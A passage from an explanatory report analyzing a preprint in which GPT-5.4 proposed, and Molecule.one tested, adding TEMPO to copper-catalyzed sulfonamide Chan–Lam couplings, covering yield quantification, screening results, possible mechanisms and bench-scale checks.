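A three-minute analysis leaves little time to separate a crude mixture, and two compounds that emerge together can be mistaken for one. To check for this, Rzymkowski and colleagues reanalyzed a subset of the second campaign (the best TEMPO recipe and its controls) with a method that took almost twice as long, and found no significant difference in the conclusions.

### From light absorption to yield

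To correct for how strongly a compound absorbs light, chemists normally prepare a pure sample of known concentration. *Calibration-free reaction yield quantification by HPLC with a machine-learning model* notes that this is tedious for low-yielding reactions and difficult at very small scales. Before starting the screen, Molecule.one would have had to make and purify 96 products, many of them from couplings that hardly work.

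The caffeine added to each well came to 0.1 µmol, or one molecule for every four sulfonamide molecules at the start. In the simplest form of the calculation, the yield is:

yield = 0.25 × (product signal ÷ caffeine signal) × (caffeine's absorption per molecule ÷ product's absorption per molecule)

If the two signals are equal and both compounds absorb equally strongly, the yield is 25%. If the product absorbs twice as strongly as the caffeine, equal signals mean a yield of 12.5%. Because the caffeine goes in before filtration, liquid lost afterward reduces both signals by the same proportion and doesn't affect the calculated yield.

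The last term is difficult to determine because nobody has measured how strongly most of these products absorb. Molecule.one predicted it with density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for calculating how electrons behave in a molecule. The company had written in 2025 that its analysis software relied on both machine learning and quantum calculations. It keeps this prediction and the final yield calculation confidential, so another laboratory could repeat the reactions and compare the raw signals but could not recalculate the percentages.

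According to the public part of the method, the laboratory measured caffeine at one wavelength, 254 nanometers, but added up each product's signal over the full range. The real formula must therefore be more complicated than the one above. Calculations of this type often place an absorption band at slightly the wrong wavelength, and using the full range reduces the resulting error, because a small shift changes the total much less than the value at a single point. For some signals, the company's software also counted only the part of the peak above half its height, which leaves out about a quarter of the area of a symmetrical, bell-shaped peak. The confidential step may correct for that.

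*Calibration-free reaction yield quantification* describes a published method of the same general kind, in which a machine-learning model predicts how strongly each product absorbs. Molecule.one's approach is thus not unusual in principle, but outsiders have no figure for its typical error on sulfonamides. Byrski also warned Buntz that measured yields tend to be lower in microliter reactions than in larger ones because of effects specific to the scale.

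### Results at 10 mol% copper

The mean estimated yield across the 96 pairs rose from 12.2% without an added oxidant to 19.6% with one equivalent of TEMPO. The hit rate, the share of reactions with estimated yields above 30%, rose from 9.9% to 26.6%. Rzymkowski and colleagues chose the best recipe by its hit rate because they wanted conditions that work on many molecules. They describe the improvement as modest in absolute terms.

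The number of useful couplings rose from about 10 to about 26. These counts are approximate because the reported hit rates, 9.9% and 26.6%, work out to about 9.5 and 25.5 pairs out of 96. The preprint does not explain the fractions, but the laboratory may have excluded some wells or combined two measurements of each well.

For this comparison, Rzymkowski and colleagues selected the recipe that performed best for each oxidant at 10 mol% copper. The table shows these recipes. Every solvent mixture also contained DMA.

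| Added oxidant | Dose (mol%) | Base | Solvent | Mean yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Cesium fluoride | Dioxane | 12.2% |
| TEMPO | 100 | Potassium carbonate | Diglyme | 19.6% |
| tert-Butyl peroxide | 50 | Potassium carbonate | Diglyme | Similar to no oxidant or slightly higher |
| NMO | 100 | Potassium carbonate | Diglyme | Similar to no oxidant or slightly higher |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 50 | Potassium carbonate | Diglyme | Lower |
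| Benzoquinone | 100 | Potassium carbonate | Diglyme | Lower |
| Dess–Martin periodinane | 100 | Cesium fluoride | Diglyme | Lower |
| Selectfluor | 100 | Potassium carbonate | Dioxane and water | Lower |
| Oxone | 50 | Potassium carbonate | Dioxane and water | Lower |
| Sodium percarbonate | 50 | Cesium fluoride | Dioxane and water | Lower |
| Ammonium persulfate | 50 | 2,6-Lutidine | Dioxane and water | Lower |

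Seven of the ten oxidants did substantial harm. The preprint links this to oxidative deboronation, which strong oxidants often increased and TEMPO reduced.

These results only partly support GPT-5.4's hypothesis that mild oxidants would help. Of the three oxidants the preprint counts as mild, TEMPO raised the yield, NMO made little difference and benzoquinone lowered it. Tert-butyl peroxide, which the preprint classes as strong, did about as well as NMO. Classifying the oxidants as mild or strong would have predicted these results poorly, and a chemist who tested benzoquinone to represent the mild ones would have wrongly concluded that TEMPO wouldn't help.

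The campaign also answered GPT-5.4's question of whether an oxidant merely makes up for too little copper. The best recipe without an oxidant used 40 mol% copper, with the same base and solvent as the best TEMPO recipe, but the TEMPO recipe performed better with a quarter of the copper. The campaign provides little evidence about how much copper works best with TEMPO, because it tested TEMPO with 20 mol% copper only in pure DMA with lutidine, and with 40 mol% only in dioxane with cesium fluoride.

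### The choice of controls

In the headline comparison between 12.2% and 19.6%, the TEMPO recipe added an oxidant, but it also used potassium carbonate instead of cesium fluoride and diglyme instead of dioxane. Part of the improvement could in principle come from the base or the solvent.

The laboratory did run an exact control, the TEMPO recipe with the oxidant left out. Rzymkowski and colleagues have not published its yield from this campaign, but it was one of three oxidant-free recipes at 10 mol% copper, and they reported the best of the three. The exact control must therefore have done no better than the reported recipe on whichever measure they used to choose. Comparing TEMPO with the exact control would then show at least as large an improvement on that measure, so the base and solvent are unlikely to explain the result.

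TEMPO's advantage over four of the other oxidants is easier to interpret because only the oxidant and its dose varied. NMO, benzoquinone, tert-butyl peroxide and hydrogen peroxide all did best at this copper level with potassium carbonate in diglyme, as TEMPO did.

The evidence against Selectfluor, Oxone, percarbonate and persulfate is weaker. These compounds don't dissolve well in the organic solvents, so all their recipes contained about 7% water, and none used diglyme. None of the controls without an oxidant contained water, so the water or the dioxane, rather than the oxidants, could have caused some of the poor yields. GPT-5.4 had guarded against this problem by keeping the solvent mixture nearly constant, but the laboratory gave that up to try a wider range of solvents.

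Rzymkowski and colleagues used one equivalent of the mild oxidants but half an equivalent of the strong ones, to limit damage to the molecules. A shortage of oxidant can't explain why TEMPO did best, though. A molecule of hydrogen peroxide, persulfate or tert-butyl peroxide can take up two electrons, whereas a molecule of TEMPO takes up one, so half an equivalent of these oxidants could accept as many electrons as a full equivalent of TEMPO. NMO and benzoquinone had twice TEMPO's capacity at the doses used and still did worse.

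The published doses of two oxidants are unclear. The preprint lists Selectfluor at half an equivalent, but all five recipes in the supporting information use a full equivalent. Dess–Martin periodinane appears in neither of the preprint's two dose groups, and the supporting information gives a full equivalent. If the supporting information is right, the laboratory tested Selectfluor at twice the dose that Rzymkowski and colleagues thought prudent for a strong oxidant, which may have worsened Selectfluor's results. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between TEMPO and air.

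The evidence on deboronation is weaker than the evidence on yield. Comparing TEMPO with the highest-yielding control made the yield test stricter, but not the deboronation test. A control matched to the TEMPO reaction could have produced less phenol than the one in the preprint, especially since cesium fluoride partly changes the form of the boronic acid in solution. The first campaign alone could not rule out that the different base caused some of the drop in phenol. The second campaign addressed this by varying the amount of TEMPO while keeping the base and solvent the same.

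The laboratory also ran each combination of recipe and substrate pair only once, as the total of 5,088 reactions implies, while Gandhi and colleagues ran every reaction in their main screen three times. One failed transfer by the robot could therefore ruin the result for a single pair. Such a failure would have much less effect on an average over 96 wells, so the ranking of the oxidants is more reliable than the result for any particular pair.

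### Oxygen in the sealed plates

The controls depended on oxygen from the air that the foil sealed into each well. If it ran out, the controls would have been artificially weak, and the comparison would have overstated TEMPO's benefit. GPT-5.4's plan had listed uneven oxygen transfer as a risk and called for the same empty space, venting and shaking in every well. Rzymkowski and colleagues do not discuss whether the oxygen ran out, but their published quantities allow a rough estimate.

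Some oxygen certainly reached the copper. Without reoxidation, 10 mol% copper could give a yield of at most 5%, and the controls averaged 12.2%.

The total supply of oxygen also looks sufficient. The supporting information does not give the volume of a well, but each well had room for another 190 µL of caffeine solution after the reaction, so at least that much gas must have been above the liquid beforehand. At room temperature, 190 µL of air contains about 1.6 µmol of oxygen. Converting all 0.4 µmol of sulfonamide would take 0.2 µmol of oxygen if each molecule accepts four electrons and becomes water, or 0.4 µmol if it accepts only two and becomes hydrogen peroxide. The well therefore held at least four times the oxygen needed for complete coupling, which leaves a good deal for side reactions.

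The argon from the glovebox reduces this margin somewhat. If the staff sealed a plate immediately after taking it out, some argon would have remained in the wells. But gases mix quickly over a centimeter or so, and even if argon had filled three-quarters of the space, 0.4 µmol of oxygen would have been left.

The speed of the oxygen supply is harder to judge. Organic solvents in contact with air typically hold around one millimole of dissolved oxygen per liter, while the best recipe contained 14 millimoles of TEMPO per liter from the start. In the control wells, the oxidation of copper(I) may have been limited by how fast more oxygen dissolved, which the gentle shaking would have affected. The foil can't fully explain TEMPO's advantage, because TEMPO also helped in most of the later hand-run reactions, where a needle through the cap let in fresh air. But none of the 53 recipes used pure oxygen,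 which would have raised the dissolved amount about fivefold and tested whether a faster supply of the usual oxidant could match TEMPO.

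## The second campaign: dose, cheaper analogues and why TEMPO might help

The first campaign had tested TEMPO with potassium carbonate and diglyme, its best base and solvent, at only one dose (1 equivalent) and one copper level (10 mol%). A second campaign varied both. Byrski told Buntz that GPT-5.4 reanalyzed the first campaign's data and then proposed the second. Neither company has published the model's reasoning for this step. The laboratory ran 52 recipes on 96 substrate pairs, or 4,992 reactions. It replaced one boronic acid and two sulfonamides that had run out, so averages from the two campaigns are not strictly comparable.

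### A grid of copper and TEMPO

GPT-5.4 originally planned to use the second round to compare several oxidants on 300 pairs at very low copper levels. After TEMPO succeeded, the round became mainly an attempt to optimize it, and 42 of the 52 recipes contained it. The table shows the range of conditions in the supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues.

| Variable | Values tested |
|---|---|
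| TEMPO (mol%) | 0, 5, 25, 50, 100 or 200 |
| Copper (mol%) | 2.5, 5, 10, 20 or 40 |
| Copper source | Copper(II) acetate, triflate or chloride, or the copper(I) salt Cu(MeCN)4PF6 |
| Base | Eight bases, including three carbonates, potassium phosphate and potassium tert-butoxide |
| Boronic acid (equivalents) | 1, 1.29 or 2 |
| Solvent | DMA alone or with diglyme, dioxane or n-butanol, sometimes with water |
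| Temperature | 60 °C, with one recipe at 80 °C |
| Other additives | Two relatives of TEMPO, the amine PMP, NMO, and TEMPO mixed with NMO or benzoquinone |

Twenty of the recipes form a complete grid of four copper levels, from 2.5 to 20 mol%, and five TEMPO levels, from zero to 200 mol%. Nothing else in the grid varied, so each recipe with TEMPO has an exact control without it. The published comparison from the first campaign had no such control. Most of the other recipes changed one ingredient of the first campaign's best recipe.

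### The best recipe

The best recipe used 2 equivalents of TEMPO and 20 mol% copper acetate, with potassium carbonate in DMA and diglyme at 60 °C. Its mean estimated yield was 25.2%, compared with 16.6% without TEMPO. The hit rate, the share of pairs with yields above 30%, rose from 15.6% (15 of 96) to 37.5% (36 of 96). Adding more copper without TEMPO also helped, but much less.

At most copper levels, the mean yield generally rose with the dose of TEMPO. This makes the result more convincing, because luck usually explains part of the best score among 52 recipes but would not produce a steady trend. The best recipe had the most copper and the most TEMPO in the grid, so more of either might work better.

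Other parts of the recipe aren't fully optimized. At 10 mol% copper, replacing potassium carbonate with potassium phosphate showed an early benefit, as did replacing diglyme with n-butanol. Rzymkowski and colleagues left both changes for future work.

The laboratory also ran a recipe close to the best one from Gandhi and colleagues, with 20 mol% copper, potassium tert-butoxide and water. It used n-butanol instead of ethanol and air instead of pure oxygen. Rzymkowski and colleagues do not discuss how this recipe performed. Their main comparison fairly tests adding TEMPO to one recipe, but it doesn't show that the result is better than the best earlier method.

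TEMPO also reduced the main side reaction, oxidative deboronation, which converts the boronic acid to a phenol. At 20 mol% copper, the mean estimated yield of this reaction fell from 37.3% without TEMPO to 30.2% with 2 equivalents, so the loss of boronic acid remained substantial even under the best conditions. Oxidative homocoupling, which joins the rings of two boronic acid molecules, stayed between 2.2% and 5.9%.

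The preprint gives no figures for double arylation, although Rzymkowski and colleagues designed the screen to track it. The omission matters because GPT-5.4 had warned that faster reoxidation of copper might add a second ring to more of the product, and a chemist choosing between recipes would want to know whether it did.

### Which molecules benefited

OpenAI reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (7 of 8) and 83% of the sulfonamides (10 of 12). A molecule counts as improved if its average yield across its partners went up, even if some individual couplings got worse. OpenAI does not say how many of the 96 pairs improved.

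The preprint lists only one sulfonamide and one boronic acid as slightly worse with TEMPO. By OpenAI's count, a second sulfonamide also failed to improve. Perhaps its average barely changed, so OpenAI didn't count it as improved and the preprint didn't list it as worse.

Sulfonamides with electron-withdrawing groups were among the highest-yielding, as in the study by Gandhi and colleagues. These groups make the nitrogen a weaker electron donor, but they also make it easier for a base to remove a proton from it, which may more than compensate. One of these sulfonamides gave a good yield despite a bulky group near the reacting end of the molecule. A heavily substituted pyrazole (a five-membered ring with two nitrogen atoms) also did well, with an average yield of about 28%.

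The best boronic acid was a pyridine carrying an amide group. Phenylboronic acid and its 4-methyl relative also did consistently well, perhaps because they transfer their rings to copper easily. Of the two worst, one had a dimethylamino group attached to the benzene ring and the other had a morpholine ring, in both cases at some distance from the boron. Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that the nitrogen in these groups binds copper and poisons the catalyst. One of these two was also the boronic acid that did slightly worse with TEMPO.

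Poisoning may not be the whole explanation, because the pyridine ring of the best boronic acid also contains a nitrogen that can bind copper. Chemists could test for poisoning by adding dimethylaniline, which has the same dimethylamino group but no boron, to a pair that normally couples well. A lower yield would make poisoning more likely. When the dimethylamino group was right next to the boron, TEMPO improved the yield to an average of 21%. Rzymkowski and colleagues propose that the nitrogen there holds the copper close to the carbon–boron bond.

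TEMPO helped most with electron-poor boronic acids, which are usually difficult in Chan–Lam couplings. Another method that limits the buildup of copper(I) also works with these acids. *Recent advances in electrochemical copper catalysis for modern organic synthesis* describes a 2019 coupling by Gale-Day and co-workers that uses two copper electrodes. The current deposits unstable copper(I) on one electrode as metal, which suppresses side reactions. It then reverses to return the copper to the solution. That reaction used anilines, not sulfonamides, so it only indirectly supports the idea that TEMPO works by removing copper(I). The screen included eight boronic acids, so any trend depends on a few molecules.

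### Cheaper and less effective relatives

To find out which part of TEMPO matters, the laboratory compared it with three similar molecules. Each recipe used 1 equivalent of the additive and 10 mol% copper, half the amounts in the best recipe.

| Additive | Difference from TEMPO | Coupling | Oxidative deboronation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Hydroxy-TEMPO | An OH group on the far side of the ring | Comparable | Slightly higher |
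| 4-Oxo-TEMPO | A carbon–oxygen double bond on the far side of the ring | Much worse | Much higher |
| PMP | A methyl group on the nitrogen instead of oxygen, so no unpaired electron | Much worse | Much higher |

PMP has the same crowded ring as TEMPO and is also a base. Its failure makes it unlikely that TEMPO helps just by being bulky or by adding another amine. The nitrogen–oxygen group probably matters, but 4-oxo-TEMPO also has that group and did poorly. The carbon–oxygen double bond in 4-oxo-TEMPO draws electrons away from the ring, which could change how readily the compound exchanges electrons with copper. The compound may also have decomposed in the warm, basic mixture. Measuring how much of each additive survived would help distinguish these possibilities.

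The success of 4-hydroxy-TEMPO has a precedent in alcohol oxidation. *Homogeneous copper-catalyzed aerobic oxidation of alcohols and aldehydes*, a review by Petkov and Simeonov (2026), describes a copper method by Zhai and Ma that gave comparable results with TEMPO and with the "much cheaper" 4-hydroxy-TEMPO.

The coupling mixture might also oxidize alcohols, because it contains copper, TEMPO, a base and air, the main ingredients of many alcohol oxidations. The OH group in 4-hydroxy-TEMPO is a secondary alcohol, and oxidizing it would produce 4-oxo-TEMPO, which didn't work. Standard mixtures of copper and TEMPO oxidize primary alcohols much more readily than secondary ones, which may explain why 4-hydroxy-TEMPO survives. A reactive primary alcohol in a drug-like molecule might be oxidized.

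Cost matters because the best recipe needs so much TEMPO. Coupling 100 grams of 2-bromobenzenesulfonamide, one of the sulfonamides in the hand-run tests, would take about 132 grams of TEMPO. The plastics industry uses 4-hydroxy-TEMPO on a large scale, which keeps its price down.

A manufacturer must also remove the additive from the product. TEMPO dissolves well in the organic solvents that chemists use to extract the product, so the two tend to stay together. The OH group makes 4-hydroxy-TEMPO more soluble in water, and Rzymkowski and colleagues say that a simple wash removes it cleanly. This is chemically reasonable, but their supporting information includes no test of the wash. They also did not try 4-hydroxy-TEMPO at the dose and copper level of the best recipe.

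Rzymkowski and colleagues also point out that TEMPO still helped at 2.5 to 10 mol% copper, which would leave less metal to remove. But copper is a smaller concern than some other metals. Petkov and Simeonov cite guidelines that allow up to 340 parts per million of copper in an oral medicine, compared with 10 for palladium. A manufacturer might therefore gain more from lowering the dose of TEMPO than from reducing copper further.

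### Faster reoxidation of copper

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study of how TEMPO improves the sulfonamide coupling. TEMPO may help by converting copper(I) back to copper(II) faster or more cleanly than air does.

TEMPO does something similar in alcohol oxidation. In the mechanism that Petkov and Simeonov attribute to Sheldon's group, copper(I) combines with TEMPO. The complex reacts with an alcohol to give copper(II) with the alcohol's oxygen attached, and TEMPO leaves as TEMPO-H. If a primary sulfonamide can take the alcohol's place, the same step would return the copper to copper(II) and attach the sulfonamide's nitrogen to it. This would be especially useful for a nitrogen that binds copper weakly, but nobody has shown that the reaction happens with sulfonamides.

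A simple shortage of oxidant does not explain why the mean yield kept rising as the TEMPO dose increased to 2 equivalents. Each coupling releases two electrons and each TEMPO molecule takes up one, so half an equivalent is enough for a 25% yield even without air. TEMPO may need a higher concentration to reach copper(I) before oxygen does, or side reactions may use some of it up. Oxygen may also regenerate TEMPO more slowly here than in alcohol oxidations, which need much less of it.

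If reoxidation were the bottleneck, benzoquinone, another mild oxidant, should also have helped, but it lowered the yield in the first campaign. It may have damaged the boronic acid or interfered with the copper in some other way. TEMPO could still work by speeding up reoxidation, but adding a mild oxidant clearly isn't enough on its own to raise the yield.

### Protection of the boronic acid

Rzymkowski and colleagues favor the idea that TEMPO helps by preserving the boronic acid, though they say it needs further study. The lower level of deboronation with TEMPO supports this, as does the finding that the TEMPO relatives that gave less product also gave more phenol.

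However, cause and effect could run the other way. Coupling and deboronation compete for the same boronic acid, so faster coupling leaves less to turn into phenol. The amounts are consistent with either explanation. In an average well, TEMPO increased the desired product by about 0.034 µmol. The fall in deboronation corresponds to 0.028 µmol of boronic acid if the percentages are relative to the sulfonamide, or 0.037 µmol if they are relative to the boronic acid.

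It is also unclear how often the boronic acid ran out. In the average control well, the desired product and the products of oxidative deboronation and homocoupling account for only about half of the boronic acid. The rest may have remained unreacted or undergone protodeboronation. If much of it was still available after 18 hours, protecting a little more from side reactions would not have helped the coupling.

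One way TEMPO could protect the boronic acid is by shortening the life of copper(I), which Vantourout and colleagues found converts boronic acids to phenols faster than copper(II) does. TEMPO would then speed up reoxidation and protect the boronic acid through the same process. This would also help explain why TEMPO's effect was so clear at 20 mol% copper, where there is more copper(I) to degrade the boronic acid.

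Alternatively, TEMPO might reduce the amount of peroxide and related species that form when air oxidizes copper(I). *Harnessing redox properties of organic persistent radicals in SET-induced transformations* describes a light-driven alcohol oxidation in which TEMPO-H reacts with one of these species, superoxide. But when superoxide takes a hydrogen atom, it becomes a form of hydrogen peroxide, which also attacks boronic acids. TEMPO would probably protect boronic acids better by reacting with copper(I) before oxygen does. Lam's isotope experiments also weigh against the peroxide explanation, because they traced the oxygen in the phenol to water, whereas peroxides would supply oxygen from the air.

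### Capture of radicals

If some of the boronic acid breaks down through short-lived radicals, TEMPO could interrupt that breakdown by trapping them. But if the desired coupling also depends on free radicals, TEMPO should lower its yield.

The light-dependent reaction in *Autocatalytic photoredox Chan-Lam coupling of free diaryl sulfoximines with arylboronic acids* gave a yield of only 16% with 1 equivalent of TEMPO. The sulfonamide coupling improved with twice that dose, so its main route probably doesn't involve free radicals that TEMPO can trap.

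*High-turnover copper-catalyzed amination of aryl bromides* reports another case in which 1 equivalent of TEMPO slowed a copper reaction and lowered its yield. TEMPO may have trapped radicals, but it may also have oxidized the copper. Reactions of this type are usually thought to start from copper(I), whereas Chan–Lam coupling starts from copper(II), so the same oxidation could harm this amination but help Chan–Lam coupling.

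TEMPO may still capture radicals in a side reaction. GPT-5.4's plan included looking for the products that TEMPO forms with aromatic ring radicals, but Rzymkowski and colleagues do not report finding any or say whether they looked.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of whether TEMPO protects the boronic acid would leave out the sulfonamide, so that no coupling competes with deboronation. This could be done by repeating the copper(I) acetate experiment of Vantourout and colleagues with TEMPO added.

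Removing the air would test whether TEMPO can reoxidize copper by itself. *A combined experimental and computational study of ligand-controlled Chan-Lam coupling of sulfenamides* reports a yield of 87% under oxygen and 8% without it, close to the 5% that the copper alone could provide. For the sulfonamide reaction with 20 mol% copper, the limit without another oxidant is 10%. A higher yield under argon would show that TEMPO can reoxidize copper without oxygen. The same experiment would show whether TEMPO still reduces deboronation when air cannot produce peroxides.

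Varying the amount of boronic acid would help too. If TEMPO works mainly by preserving the boronic acid, its advantage should shrink when there is a large excess. The second campaign included a TEMPO recipe with 2 equivalents of boronic acid, but no matching recipe without TEMPO. Measurements during the reaction, rather than only after 18 hours, would show when TEMPO's benefit appears. Faster coupling from the start would suggest that copper reoxidation is the bottleneck, while a benefit that appears only later would point toward protection of the boronic acid.

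One test, which might not need any new reactions, is to search the existing mass spectrometry data from thousands of wells containing TEMPO for the products of trapped ring radicals. For now only Molecule.one can do this, because it has no plan to release the raw data.

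## Bench-scale tests by human chemists

Molecule.one's chemists also ran the TEMPO coupling by hand, in glass vials, on 14 substrate pairs. OpenAI says they did this because very small reactions sometimes produce artifacts that disappear at a larger scale, and because chemists customarily run such tests before publishing in a journal.

Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, list several causes of such artifacts. Heat, gases and dissolved molecules move differently in a small volume, and mixing, the grinding of solids and the ratio of surface to volume also change. The TEMPO coupling is vulnerable because it depends on a solid base and on oxygen from the air. Gandhi and colleagues had to make adjustments for larger reactions, and they attributed much of this to undissolved solids.

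Even so, there was reason to expect the result to hold at bench scale. Ahlbrecht and colleagues, who analyzed 66,000 plate reactions run at the drug company Roche, report that their most successful plate conditions usually give qualitatively the same outcome at a larger scale. In one of their earlier projects, high, medium and low plate readings matched the yields of purified product in 14 examples.

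### From the plate to the vial

Each vial contained 0.225 millimoles (mmol) of sulfonamide, or about 50 mg, which is roughly 560 times as much as a well in the screen. The chemists used only about 190 times as much liquid, so the concentration tripled from 14 to 42 mmol per liter. Rzymkowski and colleagues chose the higher concentration because it is closer to normal laboratory practice.

The chemists stirred each vial with a magnetic bar, whereas a machine had shaken the plates. They let in air through a syringe needle in the cap. They used the same temperature, reaction time, 1.29 equivalents of boronic acid and solvent mixture as in the plates, including the 30% dimethylacetamide that only the plate format had required. Keeping these conditions made the vials easier to compare with the plates, though another solvent might have worked better.

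### Four pairs from the screen

For the first set, Rzymkowski and colleagues picked four pairs that had given relatively high yields with TEMPO in the screen. Each pair had a different sulfonamide and a different boronic acid. These runs could test whether the effect also occurs outside the plate, but not how common it is, because the pairs were selected for their yields.

The TEMPO reactions contained 1 equivalent of TEMPO and 10 mol% copper, while the controls contained 40 mol% copper and no added oxidant. These copper levels had worked best with and without TEMPO, respectively, in the first campaign. The chemists analyzed a sample of each crude mixture by liquid chromatography, then purified the product and measured the yield by quantitative NMR (qNMR). *Research Progress of NMR in Natural Product Quantification* explains that the area of a qNMR signal is proportional to the number of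 hydrogen atoms producing it, so comparing the product's signal with that of a weighed standard gives the amount of product without a calibration curve.

The table shows both measurements. The crude ratio is the product's signal divided by that of the standard in the unpurified mixture.

| Sulfonamide | Ring on the boronic acid | qNMR yield, control → TEMPO | Crude ratio, control → TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
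| 2-Bromobenzenesulfonamide | Fluoropyridine | 10% → 33% | 0.50 → 1.87 |
| 4-Nitrobenzenesulfonamide | Trifluoromethylpyridine | 27% → 59% | 2.26 → 7.21 |
| 4-Bromo-3-fluorobenzenesulfonamide | Benzene | 49% → 42% | 2.60 → 2.12 |
| 5-Bromothiophene-2-sulfonamide | Chloropyridine | 36% → 99% | 2.19 → 6.63 |

Three yields more than doubled with a quarter of the copper. In the last pair, the increase from 36% to 99% gave about 50 mg more product from the same 55 mg of sulfonamide. The preprint gives no figures for double arylation, but a 99% yield leaves almost no sulfonamide that could have gained a second ring. The 99% figure may be a little too high, because filtration, extraction and chromatography normally lose some product.

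Three of the four sulfonamides carry a bromine atom. Copper can also join nitrogen to a ring carbon that carries a halogen. Gandhi and colleagues blamed this reaction, called Ullmann coupling, for low yields with some of their sulfonamides. Rzymkowski and colleagues confirmed by NMR that all four reactions gave the intended product with the bromine still in place. A chemist could later use that bromine to attach another group.

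The third pair did slightly worse with TEMPO. In the second campaign, where both recipes contained the same amount of copper, TEMPO had on average improved reactions with this pair's boronic acid, phenylboronic acid. In the vials, the control contained four times as much copper as the TEMPO recipe, and for this pair the extra copper may have helped as much as TEMPO did.

Changing the copper and the oxidant together could also make TEMPO's benefit look larger than it was. A high copper level was best on average, but it could have lowered the yield for an individual pair. For example, air might have produced more peroxides as it reoxidized more copper(I), and peroxides may attack boronic acids. Part of the apparent gain from TEMPO would then come from using less copper.

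The air supply could also have favored the reactions with TEMPO. The liquid filled about 5.4 mL of a 10 mL vial, leaving roughly 0.04 mmol of oxygen in the air above it. Complete coupling needs at least 0.11 mmol, so much of the oxygen would have had to enter through the needle. If it entered too slowly, the controls would have run short of oxidant, while the TEMPO reactions started with enough extra oxidant for a 50% yield.

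A shortage of oxygen can't easily explain the gain in the first pair, because the control contained enough copper to give a 20% yield without air but reached only 10%. TEMPO also did more than replace missing air, since 1 equivalent of TEMPO and 10 mol% copper could together account for a yield of at most 55%, and the last pair reached 99%. A control under pure oxygen would help show whether a shortage of oxygen explains the other two gains.

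### Ten more boronic acids

The second set tested the effect of the boronic acid more systematically. The chemists paired each of ten boronic acids with one of two sulfonamides and used 20 mol% copper both with and without TEMPO, which removed the problem of unequal copper. Nine of the ten boronic acids had not appeared in either campaign, so most of these runs tested whether TEMPO helps with new molecules, which is a harder test than repeating a result from the screen.

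The table gives the crude ratios that Rzymkowski and colleagues report, with the change calculated from them.

| Pair | Electron-poor boronic acid? | Control | TEMPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.79 | 2.17 | 2.7 times |
| 2 | Yes | 2.00 | 3.23 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | Yes | 2.00 | 3.57 | 1.8 times |
| 4 | No | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.9 times |
| 5 | No | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.2 times |
| 6 | Yes | 1.03 | 2.17 | 2.1 times |
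| 7 | Yes | 1.30 | 3.85 | 3.0 times |
| 8 | Yes | 0.42 | 7.69 | 18 times |
| 9 | No | 7.14 | 12.50 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | Yes | 1.69 | 3.57 | 2.1 times |

Eight pairs improved and two did worse. The preprint reports an average gain of roughly twofold among the eight, which matches their median of 2.1. Pair 8 alone raises their mean to about 4.2. It also had the lowest control result, and a control that failed for an unrelated reason would produce the same large gain, so repeating that reaction would be worthwhile.

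In pair 5, however, TEMPO cut the amount of product by about three-quarters. The drop in pair 4 is small enough to be measurement error.

In the second set, TEMPO improved the reactions of all seven electron-poor boronic acids and one of the other three. The first set fits this pattern. Its three successes used electron-poor pyridines with a fluorine, chlorine or trifluoromethyl group, and its one failure used a plain benzene ring. Across both sets, TEMPO helped with all ten electron-poor boronic acids and one of the four others. If the three failures had fallen at random among the 14 pairs, all three would have been among the four that were not electron-poor about once in 90 times.

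This agrees with the screen, where electron-poor boronic acids also gained most. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which molecules the chemists chose. A set with as many electron-rich boronic acids as electron-poor ones would probably have shown fewer improvements. Chemists coupling an electron-rich boronic acid may benefit from also running the reaction without TEMPO.

### Eleven of fourteen

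Together, the two sets give the totals that OpenAI announced. Eleven of the 14 pairs improved, three in the first set and eight in the second. The amount of product more than doubled in eight pairs, three from the first set and five from the second (pairs 1, 6, 7, 8 and 10). OpenAI's chart, which Buntz reproduces, labels the three pairs that did not improve as P03, P08 and P09. If the labels follow the preprint's order, these are the phenylboronic acid pair and pairs 4 and 5 of the second set.

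The count of 11 pairs that improved is more reliable than the count of eight that at least doubled. Pairs 6 and 10 both improved by a factor of only 2.11, so an error of little more than 5% could bring either one below two. Rzymkowski and colleagues report one result for each reaction and no repeats, so readers can't tell how much the figures would vary between runs. But if TEMPO made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more of the 14 would go up only about 3% of the time.

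The tests also covered only 14 pairs, compared with 96 in each campaign. The largest reaction made less than a tenth of a gram, so the tests provide little evidence of how the coupling would work in a factory. The chemists worked for the company that had run the screen, so their tests are not a substitute for replication by an outside laboratory.

### Ratios instead of yields

For the second set, Rzymkowski and colleagues published only the crude ratios. These can be used to compare the same product with and without TEMPO, but not to tell which coupling worked best, because some products absorb more light than others. In the first set, for example, a ratio of 7.21 corresponded to a yield of 59%, while a ratio of 6.63 corresponded to 99%. The 12.50 in pair 9 may therefore represent a smaller yield than the 7.69 in pair 8. A doubled ratio could also mean a rise in yield from 2% to 4% or from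 40% to 80%, and only the second would matter much to a chemist who needs the product.

Even comparisons within a pair are imperfect. In the three successful pairs of the first set, the crude ratio rose by more than the qNMR yield did. The difference was largest for the trifluoromethylpyridine, whose ratio rose 3.2-fold and yield 2.2-fold. The chemists may have lost more product while purifying the TEMPO reaction, or another compound may have added to the product's signal in the crude mixture. If another compound also added to the signal in the second set, some of the gains there are smaller than they look, and the count of eight could fall.

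Ahlbrecht and colleagues call the yield of isolated, fully characterized product the gold standard. In their own screens, they prefer not to rely on ratios to an internal standard because errors in weighing or measuring a peak can create large outliers. Rzymkowski and colleagues describe a purification procedure for both sets in the supporting information but include NMR data only for the four products of the first set. Publishing yields and spectra for the other ten products would remove much of the uncertainty.

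### An unclear dose of TEMPO

The published documents give different amounts of TEMPO for the second set. The preprint's table of results lists 2 equivalents, the dose in the best recipe from the screen. The procedure in the supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues lists 35.2 mg, or 0.225 mmol, which is 1 equivalent. The weight and the number of millimoles agree, so a single mistyped digit doesn't explain the difference. However, the same line appears in the procedure for the first set, and someone may have copied it without changing the amount.

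The improvement from TEMPO would be real at either dose, but the dose matters to anyone who wants to repeat or use the reaction. If the chemists used 1 equivalent, they got these gains with half as much TEMPO to buy and remove. In that case, they also published no bench-scale test of the best recipe, because their first set of tests used 1 equivalent of TEMPO and half that recipe's copper.

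## Who did what, and how autonomous the work was

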